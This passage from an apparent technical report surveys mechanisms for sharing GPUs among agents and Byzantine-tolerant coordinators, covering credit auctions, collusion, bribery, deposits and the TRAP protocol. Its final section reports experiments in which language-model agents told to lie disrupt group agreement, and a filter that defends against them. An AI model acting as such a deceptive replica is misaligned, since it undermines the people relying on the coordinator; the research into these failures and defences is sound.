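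Banerjee and colleagues compare the outcome with an agent's *ideal utility*. This is the value the agent would get with no competitors if it could use the resource only for its fair share of the time and saved that time for its most valuable work. They prove that an agent can secure at least

min(1/r, 1 − 1/r)

of its ideal utility, minus a term that grows only with the square root of T. The best reserve price is 2, which guarantees half. The agent's strategy is to make only the requests in its ideal plan and bid exactly r for each. The guarantee holds whatever the other agents do, even if they collude.

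Suppose A, B and C bid for the whole pool one hour at a time for 1,200 hours. Each starts with 400 credits. C has urgent work in a random third of the hours, about 400 in all, and bids 2 credits each time. A and B want to keep C out. They have to pay at least 2 credits for every hour they take from C, so their 800 credits can block at most 400 hours. That leaves 800 hours, and C has urgent work in about 267 of them. C has enough credits to pay for 200 of those, half of what it wanted.

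By comparison, taking turns can work very badly. If 100 agents each have urgent work in 1 percent of the rounds, an agent's turn coincides with its urgent work only 1 percent of the time, so it gets 1 percent of its ideal utility.

The reserve price prevents an agent from booking a long period for few credits when demand is low and blocking urgent work later. It can also waste a lot of compute, because there are only T credits in total. If every request lasts several rounds and costs at least 2 credits per round, the resource is idle at least half the time. Banerjee and colleagues prove that when requests can last many rounds, no mechanism without money can guarantee every agent more than half of its ideal utility.

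### What the credit guarantees assume

The proof assumes that an agent's requests are random and independent of its earlier requests and of everyone else's. If A and B knew which hours were urgent for C, they could spend their 800 credits on those 400 hours and leave C with almost nothing. Agents that share a compute pool may well have predictable needs, for example if they all work towards the same deadline.

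The model also assumes that a refused request disappears. This fits an astronomer who has missed an event in the sky better than an agent whose job can wait an hour. The guarantee extends to several identical items only if each agent wants at most one at a time, so it doesn't cover C's request for 10 GPUs at once.

When each request lasts a single round, researchers have found better guarantees. The table gives the fraction of ideal utility that an agent can secure over a long period.

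| Rule | Guaranteed fraction |
|---|---|
| Auction in which the agent always bids the same amount | 0.5 |
| Auction in which the agent bids a random amount | 0.59 |
| Agents only ask or don't ask, and the price depends on how many ask | 0.625 |
| Upper limit for any rule | about 0.63 |

Random bids help because an opponent that knows C always bids 2 knows how much it takes to win. In *Online Resource Sharing*, Lin, Hall and colleagues (2025) have the agent bid a random amount between 0 and about 2.41 credits whenever its work is valuable enough. They also show that no strategy that ignores the agent's remaining budget can secure more than 0.6 in this auction.

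*Robust Resource Allocation via Competitive Subsidies* (Lin, Fikioris et al., 2025) exceeds 0.6 by giving opponents fewer options. Agents can only choose whether to ask for the resource, and the coordinator randomly picks one of those that ask. If k agents ask, the winner pays (8/3) · k/(k + 1) credits, which is 1.33 credits if it asks alone and 1.78 if two ask.

The upper limit of 0.63 would hold even if every agent reported its needs honestly. When many agents each need the resource at random times, some requests collide, and at other times nobody needs it, so even a coordinator that knew every need could satisfy only about 63 percent of them.

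Csóka (2026), in *A 1.283 Price-of-Anarchy Bound for the Repeated Virtual First-Price Auction*, showed that an agent can do better in the ordinary auction if it adjusts its bids to its remaining credits and the remaining rounds. For n agents with equal budgets, the amount each can secure per round approaches

(1/n) · E[max(V₁, …, Vₙ)],

where the V's are independent draws from that agent's own distribution of values. If the value of an hour is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, each of three agents can secure an average of 1/4 per hour. A random third of the hours would give it only 1/6.

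The guarantee takes a long time to become useful. In this example, Csóka's formula gives a total after T hours of T/4 minus an error of at most 72(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/T). After 1,200 hours, T/4 is 300 and the maximum error is about 550, so the formula guarantees nothing. After 10,000 hours, or about 14 months, it guarantees about 1,800 out of 2,500. Agents may do much better in practice, but a coordinator that gives everyone a fresh set of credits each week can't rely on this proof.

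These studies measure each agent's benefit against its own ideal because, as *Robust Equilibria in Shared Resource Allocation via Strengthening Border's Theorem* (2025) notes, different agents' benefits can't be meaningfully compared without money. A coordinator can therefore guarantee A and C each a minimum, even though it can't show that A's work is worth more than C's.

A replicated coordinator also has to keep bids secret until everyone has bid, because a Byzantine replica could otherwise tell A what C has bid, and A could bid slightly more. Each agent can first send a cryptographic commitment, which fixes its bid without revealing it, and then disclose the bid once all commitments are in.

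### Averages that withstand false reports

Some coordinators allocate compute indirectly by announcing a price. The agents report how much they would use at that price, and the coordinator adjusts it until total reported use fits the supply. This lets agents keep their preferences private, but a false report can distort the price for everyone.

*Resilient Primal-Dual Optimization Algorithms for Distributed Resource Allocation* (Turan, Uribe and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the problem with five electric cars at a charging station that can supply 25 kW. All five have the same preferences, so each should get 5 kW. If an attacker replaces every message from car 1 with "1 kW", the coordinator lowers the price until the reports add up to 25 kW, with four cars reporting 6 kW and one reporting 1 kW. But car 1 responds to the same low price and also draws 6 kW, so the station has to deliver 30 kW.

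Their remedy has two parts. First, the coordinator replaces the ordinary average with one that ignores outlying reports. Let α now be the largest fraction of reports that may be false, which must be less than half. The coordinator finds the median of the N reports and averages the (1 − α)N reports closest to it. In the example, the reports are 1, 6, 6, 6 and 6. The median is 6, and the coordinator discards the 1.

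If no honest report is further than r from the honest average, the error of this estimate is at most

(2α/(1 − α)) · (1 + √((1 − α)²/(1 − 2α))) · r√d,

where d is the number of quantities in each report. For a single quantity, the error is at most 0.45r if a tenth of the reports may be false, about 1.02r for a fifth and 3.1r for two fifths. It grows without limit as α approaches one half.

Second, the coordinator sets aside enough supply for the cars whose reports it can't trust. If it knew that car 1's reports were false, it would assume car 1 draws its maximum of 7 kW, which would leave 4.5 kW for each of the others. Since it doesn't know which car's reports are false, it has to reserve 10 kW, the largest maximum of any car, and the others get 3.75 kW each. If two cars' reports may be false, the rest get only 1.67 kW each. The station avoids an overload, but much of its capacity may go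 unused.

With these changes, the procedure converges to a region around the best solution to this more cautious problem, whose size shrinks with α². If attackers can alter each agent's messages only some of the time, the coordinator can do better by comparing each agent's recent messages with one another. Turan and colleagues show that it then gets close to the solution of the original problem, as long as fewer than half of each agent's recent messages are false.

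In this model, the attacker changes messages on their way to the coordinator. Signatures would prevent that, but the same statistics also limit how far an agent's own lies can shift the average. They work best when honest agents have similar needs. Suppose A, B and C honestly report needs of 2, 4 and 10 GPUs, and the coordinator allows for one false report. It discards 10, the report farthest from the median of 4, and estimates an average need of 3 GPUs, when the true average is 5.3. The coordinator can't tell C's unusually high need from a lie.

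Robust averages can therefore help a coordinator estimate total demand, but they can't tell it how much any one agent needs.

### Measured use instead of stated need

A coordinator can also measure how much compute agents actually use. Ghodsi and colleagues suggest this as an alternative to the usual practice in 2011, which was to ask users what their tasks need.

Suppose A claims 10 GPUs, gets 4 and uses 2. If the coordinator checks after ten minutes and moves the two idle GPUs to C, then C loses 20 GPU-minutes instead of the 120 it would lose if A kept them for a one-hour grant. Measuring use also helps when an honest agent doesn't know how much it will need. Ye and Tan (2026), in *Agent Contracts*, note that the number of tokens a language-model agent will use is unpredictable and known only afterwards.

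But usage doesn't prove need, as the search company's users showed. An agent can also waste compute by accident, and a coordinator that judges need by usage would count the waste as need. Ye and Tan describe two agents that kept asking each other for clarification for eleven days in late 2025 and ran up a $47,000 bill.

The coordinator can also take GPUs away from an agent that still needs them. An agent that is loading data or waiting for another program may leave its GPUs idle for a few minutes. If the coordinator reclaims idle GPUs too quickly, agents learn to run pointless work while they wait, to keep them.

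Ye and Tan propose giving each agent a fixed budget of tokens, time and money. The system stops an agent that reaches any of these limits. An agent can pass part of its budget to other agents, but the parts can't add up to more than the whole, so it can't get a larger budget by creating helpers. The system has to enforce the limits because language models often exceed a tight budget that is only stated in their instructions. In tests on tasks that agents repeat and refine, budgets cut token use by 90 percent.

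Budgets discourage selfish agents from doing pointless work, because it leaves them less compute for their real tasks. A malicious agent may still waste its whole budget, but no more. But a fixed limit can also stop an honest agent whose task turns out to be harder than expected.

Measurements can also be false, since some machine has to report them. If the machine that holds GPUs 1 to 4 is Byzantine, it can report that A is using all four when two are idle. But several separate monitors can observe A's use, unlike its need. They could record power consumption, network traffic and running programs. If most of the monitors are honest and they measure the same thing, the replicas can take the median of their reports.

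## Game theory: participants who break the protocol for gain

Taking the median of several monitors works only if most of them are honest, and the companies that run monitors and replicas may profit from dishonesty. A Byzantine protocol withstands up to f colluding replicas whatever their motives, but more than f may deviate when cheating is profitable, because the same opportunity may tempt every owner at once. A break-in or a hardware fault usually affects only a few machines.

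Suppose the owners of A, B and C run R1, R2 and R3, and a neutral data centre runs R4. Each agent needs 10 GPUs, but there are only 12, so each gets 4, and C holds GPUs 9 to 12. R1 and R2 can sign grants that give GPUs 9 and 10 to A and GPUs 11 and 12 to B. A GPU machine that accepts f + 1 = 2 matching signatures will honour these grants. R2 and R3 could also take A's GPUs, and R1 and R3 could take B's. Any two of the three owners can gain by colluding, so we have no basis for assuming that at most one replica will deviate. A group of ten replicas could tolerate three faulty ones, but the six new replicas would also have owners who might gain by colluding.

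### The BAR model

*BAR Fault Tolerance for Cooperative Services* (Aiyer, Alvisi and colleagues, 2005) divides participants into Byzantine, altruistic and rational (BAR). Altruistic participants follow the protocol even when they would gain by breaking it, and rational participants are the ones this report calls strategic. In this model, the limit f applies only to Byzantine participants. The paper's protocol allows up to (n − 2)/3 of the replicas to be Byzantine and assumes that all the others are strategic, so it has to make honesty each strategic replica's best choice.

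The main difficulty is misconduct that leaves no proof. Two conflicting signed messages convict the signer, but a silent replica can claim that it never received a request, and a replica that reports a timeout can blame the network. Strategic replicas might do either to save bandwidth. Aiyer and colleagues modified PBFT to remove the advantage:

- A replica that is waiting for a message from another sends it nothing more until the message arrives.
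- Alternative messages cost the same to send. Reporting that a proposal never came takes as many bytes as passing on the largest possible proposal.
- A replica whose timeout messages come much too early or too late has to send extra messages as a penance.
- Replicas take turns proposing operations, so each of them benefits from keeping the service running.

Taking turns creates a new conflict of interest. A slow proposer benefits if the others wait for its operation, but they benefit from moving on to their own. The protocol therefore excludes the proposer from the steps that end its turn. This requires one extra replica, for a total of 3f + 2, or five when f = 1.

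The modified protocol is the lowest of three levels. The middle level assigns work to individual machines. A request can go through the replicas, which act as a witness. If the recipient misses the deadline, the replicas sign a statement saying so, and nobody has to rely on the requester's word. Because this is slow, two machines normally deal with each other directly and turn to the witness only if one doesn't answer. The top level is the application, which has to offer its members a lasting benefit, define what counts as a wrong answer and punish members who give one.

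Aiyer and colleagues built a backup service, BAR-B, in which members store pieces of one another's files. A member that accepts a piece signs a receipt that identifies the data. If it later returns different data, the receipt and the signed reply prove misconduct, and the others evict it. In a group of ten that tolerates two failures, a member must contribute 1.3 GB of storage to back up 1 GB. The prototype backed up 100 MB to ten machines in under four minutes, and the owner could recover the data after three failures. One decision took less than 60 milliseconds with five replicas and about 175 milliseconds with 23 replicas. PBFT took 15 milliseconds on slower hardware, mainly because it can use authentication that takes less computation than digital signatures.

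These delays would be acceptable for compute grants, but other parts of the design suit them less well. A wrong file is easy to recognise, whereas a wrong result from a rented GPU may look right. More importantly, Aiyer and colleagues assume that strategic replicas don't collude, and count any that do as Byzantine. The design therefore gives R1 a reason to send its messages but doesn't stop R1 and R2 from robbing C together.

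### How saving a few messages breaks agreement

Clement, Li and colleagues found no documented case of strategic behaviour breaking a Byzantine protocol, so they constructed an example in *BAR Primer*. They used Dolev and Strong's signed-messages algorithm, in which replicas add their signatures to a value and relay it. They assumed that each replica loses some utility when it sends a message and gains some when the group agrees.

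Suppose two of five replicas, R4 and R5, are Byzantine. R1 has to tell the others that A wants 2 GPUs. Under the protocol, R1 sends the figure to all four, and R2 relays it to everyone who hasn't signed it yet.

R2 can relay the figure to only two replicas without changing the outcome. If R1 is honest, it has already sent the figure to every replica, so R2's messages make no difference. If R1 is dishonest, at most one other replica is too, so at least one of R2's two recipients is honest and will pass the figure on to the rest. Similarly, R1 can send the figure to only three replicas, since at most two of them are dishonest.

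Each of them is right as long as everyone else follows the protocol. The table shows what can happen if they both economise.

| Round | Everyone follows the protocol | R1 and R2 economise |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | R1 sends 2 to R2, R3, R4 and R5 | R1 sends 2 to R2, R4 and R5 |
| 2 | R2 relays it to R3, R4 and R5 | R2 relays it to R4 and R5 |
| 3 | Nobody needs to act | R4 and R5 stay silent |
| Result | R1, R2 and R3 record 2 | R1 and R2 record 2, R3 records zero |

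The other three replicas disagree, even though only R1 and R2 are Byzantine and the algorithm tolerates any number of Byzantine replicas. Neither aimed to cause disagreement, and each gained only by sending one fewer message.

Clement and colleagues repaired the algorithm by requiring every replica to send every other replica exactly two messages per decision, using dummy messages if it has nothing to report. A replica that receives fewer permanently stops dealing with the sender. This rule alone would give replicas a reason to provoke such breaks, because they would then have fewer messages to send. The protocol therefore adds penance messages, which use at least as many resources as a break saves. Following the protocol is then the best choice for a replica that expects the worst from the Byzantine ones, provided that it values the service more than the resources its messages use. Byzantine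 replicas can increase that resource use by provoking breaks with every other replica. The model does not cover collusion.

### Equilibria that hold against coalitions

In a *Nash equilibrium*, nobody gains by deviating alone. Abraham, Dolev, Gonen and Halpern (2006) proposed a stronger standard that covers coalitions and Byzantine participants. Wong, Levy and colleagues, in *Regret-freedom isn’t free*, set out its parts:

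- A protocol is *k-resilient* if no coalition of up to k participants has a joint deviation that makes all its members better off.
- It is *t-immune* if no group of up to t Byzantine participants can make anyone who follows the protocol worse off.
- It is *(k,t)-robust* if it is t-immune and no coalition of up to k gains by deviating, whoever the t Byzantine participants are and whatever they do.

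A stricter version rules out deviations that benefit even one member of the coalition. It is the safer standard for companies, because a member that gains a lot can compensate one that loses a little.

The original results concern *mediators*. A mediator is a trusted party that collects everyone's information and tells each participant what to do, much as a single trusted coordinator does. The question is when participants can replace it by exchanging messages without giving a coalition new reasons to cheat. Ranchal-Pedrosa and Gramoli (2022), in *TRAP*, report two thresholds. A synchronous protocol for sharing a secret needs

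n > k + 2t,

and a later result for asynchronous networks needs

n > 3(k + t).

With one strategic and one Byzantine participant, these come to four and seven participants.

Neither result provides a coordinator whose replicas agree on grants. In an asynchronous network, no deterministic protocol can guarantee agreement if even one replica may crash. In a synchronous network, the results apply only if a (k,t)-robust equilibrium would exist with a mediator. Bei, Chen and Zhang (2012) note in *Distributed Consensus Resilient to Both Crash Failures and Strategic Manipulations* that no such equilibrium exists in their version of the agreement problem for any t of 1 or more.

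### How much certainty a strategic replica can demand

Robustness requires that a strategic replica never regret its choice, even after it learns which replicas were Byzantine and what they did. Wong and colleagues prove that whenever sending messages lowers a replica's payoff, only protocols where nobody benefits can meet this requirement.

The proof considers the first message in any useful protocol, which some replica R1 sends to another, R2. R2 may have crashed before the start, in which case R1 would have done better not to send the message, since R2 will never answer and R1 can't prove to anyone else that it sent it. So R1 regrets sending it, however few resources that took. Wong and colleagues compare this to insuring a car that nobody steals.

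Relaxing the requirement a little doesn't help much. If the replicas know which of them are Byzantine but not how those replicas will behave, then in every equilibrium nobody sends the Byzantine ones anything. If they know how the Byzantine replicas will behave but not which ones they are, there is still no equilibrium when that behaviour is to crash at the start.

Wong and colleagues therefore propose that replicas choose what is best given their expectations. A cautious replica might assume the worst case, and a bolder one might assign probabilities. They illustrate the cautious approach with a game that repeats indefinitely. In each round, a replica gets a benefit b if at least q others send it a message, and pays γ for each message it sends or receives. It keeps sending to everyone who has never failed to send to it, but sends to nobody once more than t others have failed it. When all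 strategic replicas do this, none gains by deviating alone if

b/γ ≥ [2(n − 1) − (1 − δ²)(q + t)] / δ²,

where δ is the weight a replica gives to the next round compared with this one. Take four replicas with t = 1 and q = 2. If δ is 0.5, a successful round must be worth at least 15 messages. If δ is 0.9, the formula gives 6.7, which is less than the 8 that the model assumes from the start. Replicas that expect to work together for a long time therefore cooperate more readily.

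Sending a message costs far less than an hour on several GPUs is worth, so the impossibility theorem is of little use for predicting how a real coordinator will perform. It does show that an engineer can't avoid making assumptions about what replica owners expect.

### Replicas that care who gets the GPU

Owners may also care about what the replicas decide. Bei and colleagues show how a replica can exploit this without lying about its own proposal. Suppose R1, R2 and R3 propose A, B and C for GPU 3. For two rounds they share every proposal they have seen, then choose the one that comes first in the alphabet. This protocol withstands two crashes.

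R2 wants B to win. It receives "A" from R1 in round 1 but leaves it out of its round 2 message to R3. If R1 crashed before telling R3, R3 never learns about A, and both remaining replicas choose B. If R2 hears from R1 in round 2, or finds A in R3's message, R2 chooses A as usual. R2 therefore risks nothing as long as R3 is honest.

Now suppose R3 also prefers B to A and uses the same trick. R1 tells both of them about A in round 1. In round 2, R1 messages R2 but crashes before messaging R3. R2 receives the second message from R1, so it chooses A. R3 receives nothing more about A, so it chooses B, and the two replicas grant GPU 3 to different agents.

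Bei and colleagues designed protocols that prevent such manipulation in a synchronous network, no matter how many replicas crash. Their deterministic protocol withstands two colluders, and their randomized protocol withstands n − 1. But if colluders can exchange one more set of messages after each round, no protocol can withstand even two colluders and a single crash. Owners who can communicate privately can exchange these extra messages.

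In *Rational Consensus*, Halpern and Vilaça (2020) object that Bei and colleagues consider only manipulations that are certain to leave agreement intact. A strategic replica might pretend to crash even though this could break agreement, if the risk is small enough and the gain large enough. Halpern and Vilaça allow for replicas that take such risks. They also require fairness, which means each replica's preference must have at least a 1/n chance of being chosen.

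Under these conditions, no protocol gives every replica a reason to be honest regardless of who crashes, even if there is at most one crash and messages are free. Suppose R1 favours A and all the others favour B. If R1 crashes before sending anything, the others must choose B, because they know of no replica that wants A. If R1 crashes after the decision, fairness gives A some chance of being chosen. So as R1's crash comes later and later, at some point one more message from R1, say to R2, first gives A a chance. R2 can gain by pretending that it never received this message, because the others then choose B, which R2 prefers.

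This argument requires R2 to know exactly when R1 crashes. If R2 knows only the probabilities, honesty can be its best choice. Halpern and Vilaça give a protocol that achieves this when f + 1 < n, assuming that crashes are equally likely to affect any replica and rarely cut off information completely. The protocol deters lies by making no decision if the replicas' accounts don't match. For a coordinator, this means that if one owner is caught cheating, no owner gets GPUs that round.

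Jacob-Fanani and Harel (2017), in *Impossibility of n-1-strong-equllibrium for Distributed Consensus with Rational Agents*, consider n replicas that each start with a random 0 or 1 and may privately want either result. They show that if n is even, no protocol can deter a coalition of all but one of the replicas from cheating, even if its members only lie about their starting values.

The case n = 2 shows why. If R1 and R2 both report 0, the result must be 0, and if both report 1, it must be 1. Suppose R2 has a 0 but wants the result to be 1. If it reports honestly, the result is 1 at most half the time, since R1 has a 1 only half the time. If it reports 1, the result is 1 whenever R1 has a 1, which is already half the time. To keep R2 from gaining by lying, the result must therefore be 0 when R1 reports 0 and R2 reports 1. Now suppose R1 has a 1 but wants the result to be 0. By the same reasoning,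 the result must be 1 when R1 reports 0 and R2 reports 1. No protocol can meet both requirements.

This is consistent with the protocol of Bei and colleagues that withstands n − 1 colluders, because in their setting each replica's starting value is the result it wants. Jacob-Fanani and Harel show that a known protocol deters coalitions of n − 2 in larger even groups connected in a synchronous ring. With four replicas, it deters two colluders but not three.

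### Deposits and the chance of getting caught

The only penalty for cheating in these protocols is losing access to the service. A coordinator can also require every replica owner to leave a deposit and confiscate it if the owner's replica signs two conflicting grants.

Let g be the owner's gain from a double grant, D the deposit and p the probability that someone produces both signatures while the coordinator still holds the deposit. If the owner keeps the gain either way, honesty pays when

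pD > g.

Suppose R2's owner can earn $600 by granting GPU 3 twice, and will lose the deposit for it with probability p = 0.3. The deposit must be more than $2,000 to make cheating unprofitable. With a deposit of $2,500, a cheating owner would forfeit $750 on average, which is $150 more than the gain.

Owners will want their deposits back when they leave, and allowing withdrawals can lower p. In a partially synchronous network, honest replicas can't reliably tell within any fixed period whether messages are late or someone is cheating. A dishonest owner may therefore be able to withdraw the deposit before any honest replica sees both signatures. If this halves p to 0.15, the average penalty falls to $375, and cheating becomes profitable.

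*CoBRA* (Avarikioti, Kokoris Kogias and colleagues, 2025) studies this problem in blockchains where replicas put down deposits to take part. It proves that no quorum-based protocol works in a partially synchronous network if Byzantine and strategic replicas together exceed one third of the group. In a synchronous network, the limit is two thirds.

Avarikioti and colleagues also give a protocol for synchronous networks that withstands up to one third Byzantine and one third strategic replicas. In their first version, the total value of transactions finalized before the longest possible delay has passed can't exceed the deposits. A compute coordinator could similarly limit the value of grants that take effect before conflicting signatures would be discovered. The protocol lifts the limit when at least five sixths of the replicas demonstrably support a decision. On the blockchains Ethereum and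 Cosmos, participation exceeded that level for more than 99 percent of blocks.

### TRAP pays replicas to betray a coalition

Instead of waiting for someone to discover the fraud, a coordinator can reward a member of the coalition for reporting it before any damage is done. TRAP, the protocol of Ranchal-Pedrosa and Gramoli, does this in partially synchronous networks. It requires

n > max(3k/2 + 3t, 2(k + t)),

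where k is the number of strategic replicas and t the number of Byzantine ones.

Suppose seven replicas run a coordinator with a quorum of five, the usual size for f = 2. R1 and R2 are strategic, R3 is Byzantine, and the other four are honest. The formula requires n > 6, so seven are enough, whereas an ordinary protocol would need ten to tolerate three deviating replicas. The coalition tells R4 and R5 that GPU 3 goes to A, and tells R6 and R7 that it goes to B. Each pair, together with the coalition, makes a quorum of five. If R1 turns traitor, TRAP works as follows:

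1. Before the protocol starts, each replica pays a deposit L.
2. The replicas reach a provisional decision. They use a protocol in which any disagreement leaves signed evidence against at least f + 1 replicas. Here, R4 and R5 provisionally choose A, and R6 and R7 choose B.
3. Each replica now has to send an encrypted message that confirms its decision. R1 holds its message back, which leaves both sides with four of the five they need. It waits until it has evidence from both sides, then sends that evidence in encrypted form.
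4. The replicas tell each other which encrypted messages they have received. This fixes who reported the fraud in time.
5. The replicas reveal their keys. They pay a reward R to one of those who reported the fraud, chosen at random, confiscate the deposits of the others in the coalition and settle on one of the two decisions.

Encryption hides R1's planned betrayal from R3, which could otherwise claim the reward first. If nobody had cheated, all the messages would have confirmed the same decision, which would have become final in step 5.

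The reward has to be worth more than a share of the fraud, but the confiscated deposits have to cover it. If G is the most the coalition can gain in total, Ranchal-Pedrosa and Gramoli set R = f·L and require

L > m·G / (k(f − m + 1)),

where m is the number of traitors needed to stop the fraud. In the example one is enough, because the coalition's two remaining members and either honest pair make only four. If G is $12,000, the deposit must exceed $3,000. Take L = $4,000 and R = $8,000. R3 leaves the entire gain to the strategic owners, so R1's owner can expect the following:

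| | R2 stays loyal to the coalition | R2 betrays it |
|---|---|---|
| R1 stays loyal | +$6,000 | −$4,000 |
| R1 betrays it | +$8,000 | +$2,000 on average |

The owners of R1 and R2 each do better by betraying the coalition, whatever the other does. In the bottom right cell, each has an even chance of winning $8,000 or losing $4,000. Ranchal-Pedrosa and Gramoli compare this to the prisoner's dilemma, in which two suspects each do better by informing on the other. Replicas can't profit by staging a fraud and reporting it themselves, because the $8,000 comes entirely from the coalition's deposits.

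They also prove that without such a reward, no protocol can withstand a coalition too large for ordinary Byzantine agreement if the coalition gains more from a double grant than from agreement.

TRAP exceeds the one-third limit of Avarikioti and colleagues, but under different assumptions. Their theorem covers protocols in which a quorum's votes are enough to settle a decision and clients don't watch the replicas at work. TRAP adds a stage that can overturn the provisional result, assumes a known limit on the gain and keeps the deposits throughout. It also assumes that messages are free. If they cost anything, the theorem of Wong and colleagues rules out perfect robustness, although a cost of a few cents would hardly change a decision about $8,000.

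### Bribes from outside and owners with unknown aims

A deposit deters an owner only if the designer has correctly estimated the owner's total gain from cheating. With the ordinary deposit of $2,500, R2's owner was $150 better off being honest, so an outsider could make cheating more profitable with a bribe of $151. If a group of four already has one Byzantine replica, that bribe is enough to break the group's guarantees. This is a serious weakness for GPUs, because an hour of computing may cost a few dollars, while ruining a job through a double grant may be worth far more to a competitor.

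TRAP accounts for bribes only by including them in G. Suppose an outsider promises R1's and R2's owners another $5,000 each if the double grant succeeds. Each owner now earns $11,000 if both go through with the fraud, compared with $8,000 for an owner who alone betrays it. If they trust each other, the fraud goes ahead. A deposit of more than $5,500 would restore the incentive to betray, but the coordinator would have to know the size of the bribe in advance.

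Avarikioti and colleagues assume that strategic replicas ignore promises that the system itself can't guarantee. Bribery may therefore be easier than in their model among companies that do other business together and can return favours later.

*Playing the SMR Game with Existential Honesty* (2026) goes further and assumes that no voting replica is honest, and that strategic ones may take bribes. Earlier work had shown that a client relying on a certificate alone can't be safe under these conditions. In this paper, clients also fetch past certificates from an honest machine that stores the record but doesn't vote. No two honest clients then accept conflicting records, whatever the voters do. For shared compute, A would check with an independent archive of signed grants before starting work on GPU 3. Even with the archive, bribed replicas can still try to keep C's requests out of the record.

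Some owners may not care about the money. R2's owner might want C's job to fail however much money that lost them, or R2 might be run by an AI agent whose aims nobody knows and whose user paid the deposit. In both cases, the calculation lacks a figure it needs for what the replica's controller gains and loses. Aiyer and colleagues count a participant with unknown aims as Byzantine. The table applies this to TRAP when three replicas may deviate.

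| Replicas that respond to money (k) | Replicas with unknown aims (t) | Replicas TRAP needs |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 7 |
| 2 | 1 | 7 |
| 1 | 2 | 8 |
| 0 | 3 | 10 |

If nobody knows what any of the three participants wants, TRAP needs as many replicas as an ordinary Byzantine protocol. Ranchal-Pedrosa and Gramoli's example has seven generals, one open to bribes and two Byzantine, but their condition requires eight.

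### The price of malice

Malicious agents can also harm others without breaking the coordinator's rules, by using the pool badly. Moscibroda, Schmid and Wattenhofer (2006) introduced the *price of malice* to measure this harm. It is the ratio of the selfish participants' total cost when some others are malicious to their total cost when everyone is selfish. A ratio of 1 means the malicious participants do no harm.

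Suppose there are two machines, and a job takes as many hours as there are jobs on its machine. Four selfish agents have one job each and choose their own machine. They end up with two jobs on each machine, so every job takes two hours, for a total of eight. Then a malicious agent adds two pointless jobs. Wherever it puts them, the other agents move their jobs until each machine has three. Their four jobs now take three hours each, or 12 in total, so the price of malice is 12/8 = 1.5. With four pointless jobs, it would be 2. Limiting how many jobs one agent can submit therefore limits the damage it can do.

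Clement and colleagues summarise a study by Moscibroda and colleagues of a game about computer viruses. Each participant decides whether to pay for protection before a virus strikes at a random point. Protection costs far less than infection. Malicious participants try to maximise the number of infections, and they usually make everyone else worse off, but they can also make the group better off. Selfish participants tend to buy too little protection because they ignore the benefit to their neighbours. If they fear malicious participants enough, more of them protect themselves, and the group may do better than it would with no malicious members.

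Roth (2008) studied congestion games like the one with two machines, in which delay grows in proportion to load. His bounds on the price of malice hold even if the malicious participants aren't trying to do harm, so they also cover agents with unknown aims. The selfish participants don't need to have reached an equilibrium, as long as each does about as well over time as it would have done by sticking to any single choice.

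## Experiments: language-model agents reaching agreement with liars present

The theorems assume that every honest replica follows its protocol exactly. A designer could instead give each replica a language model and have the models talk until they agree. Researchers usually call the participants in experiments on this design agents, but they make the decision together, so they are replicas and the 3f + 1 requirement applies to them. Meeting that requirement guarantees only that a suitable protocol exists, and a conversation between language models may not be one.

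### A number game that a short program would win

In *Can AI Agents Agree?*, Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026) asked groups of language models to agree on a whole number from 0 to 50. Each model starts with a random number. In every round it proposes a number with a short reason, reads the other proposals and votes to stop or continue. The game ends when two thirds of the group vote to stop, or after 50 rounds. Agreement is valid only if all honest models hold the same number and one of them started with it. No model has a reason to prefer one number to another.

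When nobody lies, a short program would win this game every time. All replicas see the same list of starting numbers, so they agree after one round if each picks the smallest. The language models reached valid agreement in only 41.6 percent of 600 runs without liars. The results depended on the model, the size of the group and the wording of the instructions:

| Runs without liars | Valid agreement |
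|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, a small open model | 15.8% |
| Qwen3-14B, a larger version | 67.4% |
| Groups of 4, both models | 46.6% |
| Groups of 16, both models | 33.3% |
| Qwen3-14B, told that there may be liars | 59.1% |
| Qwen3-14B, not told about liars | 75.4% |

Leaving out the warning also halved the time that Qwen3-14B needed to agree. Warning the models about liars may therefore slow routine agreement, even if no liar ever appears.

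### One to four liars among eight honest replicas

Berdoz and colleagues then added one to four liars to eight honest copies of Qwen3-14B, with 25 runs for each number of liars. Even one liar made agreement collapse. Most failed runs timed out, and few ended with a wrong result. Up to three liars are within the theoretical limit, but four exceed it, since groups of 11 and 12 can each tolerate only three.

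The voting rule explains some of the stalls. A group of 12 needs eight votes to stop, so if four liars keep voting to continue, all eight honest models must vote to stop in the same round. But a group of nine with one liar needs only six votes, and the eight honest models still often stalled.

A coordinator that stalls like this wastes GPUs but doesn't grant the same GPU twice. However, the test doesn't show that wrong decisions would be rare in practice. The liars had instructions to prevent agreement, and none of them had a particular number to promote. A replica whose owner wants more GPUs would try to steer the group towards a particular division.

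The liars were also weaker than the Byzantine replicas in the theorems. They had to send the same message to everyone, and they couldn't forge identities or suppress messages. Under these rules, a program could reach agreement in one round with any number of liars, because all honest replicas would see the same list and could take its median. The median might be a liar's number, which this game counts as invalid.

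### A filter that discards extreme numbers

In *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI*, Anand and Pappas (2026) put a small program between the incoming messages and the models. It sorts the numbers a replica received, discards the f smallest and the f largest, and shows the model only the rest. The idea comes from 1980s work on approximate agreement, in which the replicas' final values only have to be close to one another.

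Suppose seven replicas estimate how many GPUs in a pool of 50 are idle, and at most two of the replicas are lying. The five honest replicas report 20, 21, 22, 23 and 24.

| The liars report | Numbers left after filtering | Average without the filter | Average with the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 and 50 | 22, 23, 24 | 30 | 23 |
| 0 and 50 | 21, 22, 23 | 22.9 | 22 |
| 24 and 24 | 22, 23, 24 | 22.6 | 23 |

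With at most two liars, every number that remains after filtering is within the range of the honest numbers. The filter doesn't identify the liars, however, and in the first row it discards two honest numbers, 20 and 21, along with the two false ones.

Anand and Pappas tested the filter on 15 honest copies of Llama-3.2-3B, a model even smaller than those Berdoz and colleagues used. The models again had to agree on a number from 0 to 50, but they saw only the proposals from the previous round. A run succeeded if all honest models held the same number at the end, even if none had started with it. Some liars pushed the group towards high numbers and others towards low ones.

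With 15 honest replicas, a suitable protocol can tolerate up to seven liars. The unfiltered models often failed with far fewer liars, and giving them 30 rounds instead of 10 didn't reliably help. With the filter, they agreed in almost every run.

Those runs assumed that the program knew the number of liars. In another test, Anand and Pappas always set f to 6, whatever the true number was, and ran each case ten times:

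| Actual liars | Agreement without the filter | Agreement with the filter |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 100% |
| 2 | 30% | 100% |
| 4 | 20% | 100% |

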